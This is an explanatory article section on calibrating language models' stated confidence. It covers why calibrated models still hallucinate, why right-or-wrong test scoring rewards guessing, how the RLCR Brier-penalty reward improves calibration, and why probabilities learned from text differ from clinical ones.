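Stated confidence can still help rank answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A mathematician could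 use this ranking to decide which problems to try first, but it doesn't show that the model settles 60% of the conjectures it gives a 60% chance.

Stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the assistants the same answer either as the assistant's own or as the user's. On average, the assistants' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. Presenting it as the user's lowered ECE by 0.18. But the researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have lowered ECE. A hospital that asks only about the model's chosen diagnosis might gain less from presenting it as the user's.

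### Why a calibrated model can state falsehoods

A model that has never seen a certain person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. But when a user asks for the date, the program picks one of the 365 and prints it without its probability. When Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Sampling several answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, would show that such an answer is a guess.

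Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting text leads to such falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if everything in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half false, and sort them by whether the model's probability for each is above a fixed threshold. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − (true statements / false statements) − δ

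where the error rate is how often the model's own statements are false. The last term, δ, compares how often the model's own statements and the real text exceed the threshold. It is a simple measure of miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy keeps it small.

For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting is no better than a coin toss and puts about half the statements in the wrong group. There are 364 false dates for each true one. If the text always gives a date and δ is zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, so the model is wrong more than 99% of the time.

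Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts there are using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample estimates how much of the distribution the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. The correction is 0.12 for a million examples, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%, and 0.015 for a hundred million, which lowers it to about 18%.

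Some systems could avoid these errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements, and neither would one that gives answers from a database of known facts and otherwise says "I don't know". But neither would match the distribution of ordinary text, in which people rarely write about birthdays they don't know. Training a language model to fit the whole distribution can therefore conflict with avoiding falsehoods.

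According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, recurring patterns such as grammar don't lead to unavoidable errors, unlike one-off details.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is never worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring.

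They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is above t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, as in the RadLE 2.0 test of X-ray diagnosis for answers with full confidence. For t = 0.9 it is 9 points. A hospital could choose t to suit the harm of a wrong diagnosis, which is the same reasoning as the treatment threshold.

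Some companies have already trained their models to abstain more often. The Decoder reports that Meta almost halved Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate by having the model decline to answer more often. Grok 4.5, by contrast, hallucinates more than its predecessor despite having more knowledge.

The proposed tests still don't require a model to give the probability that a doctor needs. As in RadLE 2.0, the model only has to determine whether its confidence is above the threshold.

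### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a probability by adding a Brier penalty to the reward. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and states a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

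c − (q − c)²

A wrong answer receives a reward of −0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and −0.09 at 0.3. A right answer receives 0.99 at 0.9 and 0.51 at 0.3. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 gives a higher average reward (0.09) than stating 0.9 (−0.27).

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence is p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

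Log loss would not work as the penalty here, although it is also proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would get 0, so the model would get a higher reward for the wrong answer. The Brier penalty avoids this because it is never more than 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make the answers to many questions uncertain. The table compares stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, with stated confidence after RLCR. It also includes a classifier, a separate model of the same size trained to predict when the ordinary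 model's answers are right. "Other tasks" are six sets of questions not used in training.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: Brier | Other tasks: accuracy (%) | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
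| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was right 63% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, so it must have output a confidence of almost 100% on every question. Recalibration could at best have replaced all those confidences with 63%. Changing the reward made the confidences informative but lowered accuracy by about one point.

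The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, so correcting the model after training also worked, but it required a second large model that processed each question and answer. On maths problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier also reached 0.10 and had a better Brier score than RLCR (0.15 against 0.17). Fine-tuning on 500 worked examples before RLCR improved the Brier score to 0.14, but accuracy on unrelated tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

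The reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues added such a prompt to the ordinary model before it stated its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip this reasoning.

Several papers develop the method further. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) moves from a single answer to a distribution over answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence, and warns that some earlier rewards are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between q and c, a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by always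 stating 100% confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a proper reward gives the right incentive but doesn't guarantee a calibrated model.

### Text, patients and roads

A language model is trained to predict the probability of the next words given the words so far. Even a model that did this perfectly could be badly wrong about the probability that a particular patient is ill, which is the probability a doctor needs.

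Suppose 30% of published descriptions of patients with a certain kind of headache end in a diagnosis of a brain tumour, because doctors mostly write about unusual cases. In a clinic, the share might be 1%. A model that matches the text perfectly would complete such a description with "tumour" 30% of the time, and more training on the same text would not correct this. A hospital that relied on the model's estimate and scanned everyone with a risk above 10% would scan all of these patients. Stories about a child standing beside a road probably also end in an accident far more often than real encounters do, because people rarely write about cars that pass safely.

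Training text also contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models can repeat them. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that can occur in the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's errors isn't a hallucination.

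A model could be calibrated on medical exam questions and still be miscalibrated on patients. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that 93% of GPT-4's answers to US medical exam questions were right when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. For GPT-3.5, only 55% were right at a similar probability. But exam writers decide how often each illness appears, select the relevant facts and make sure that one option is correct, and nobody does this for a clinic.

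To get probabilities about patients, engineers have to train or correct a model on patient outcomes. The RLCR reward would allow this because it requires only a record of whether each answer was right. A hospital could compare the model's diagnoses with later test results and reward it accordingly. The hospital would still have to recheck the model wherever the patients or questions differ from those in training, since RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on tasks outside its training.
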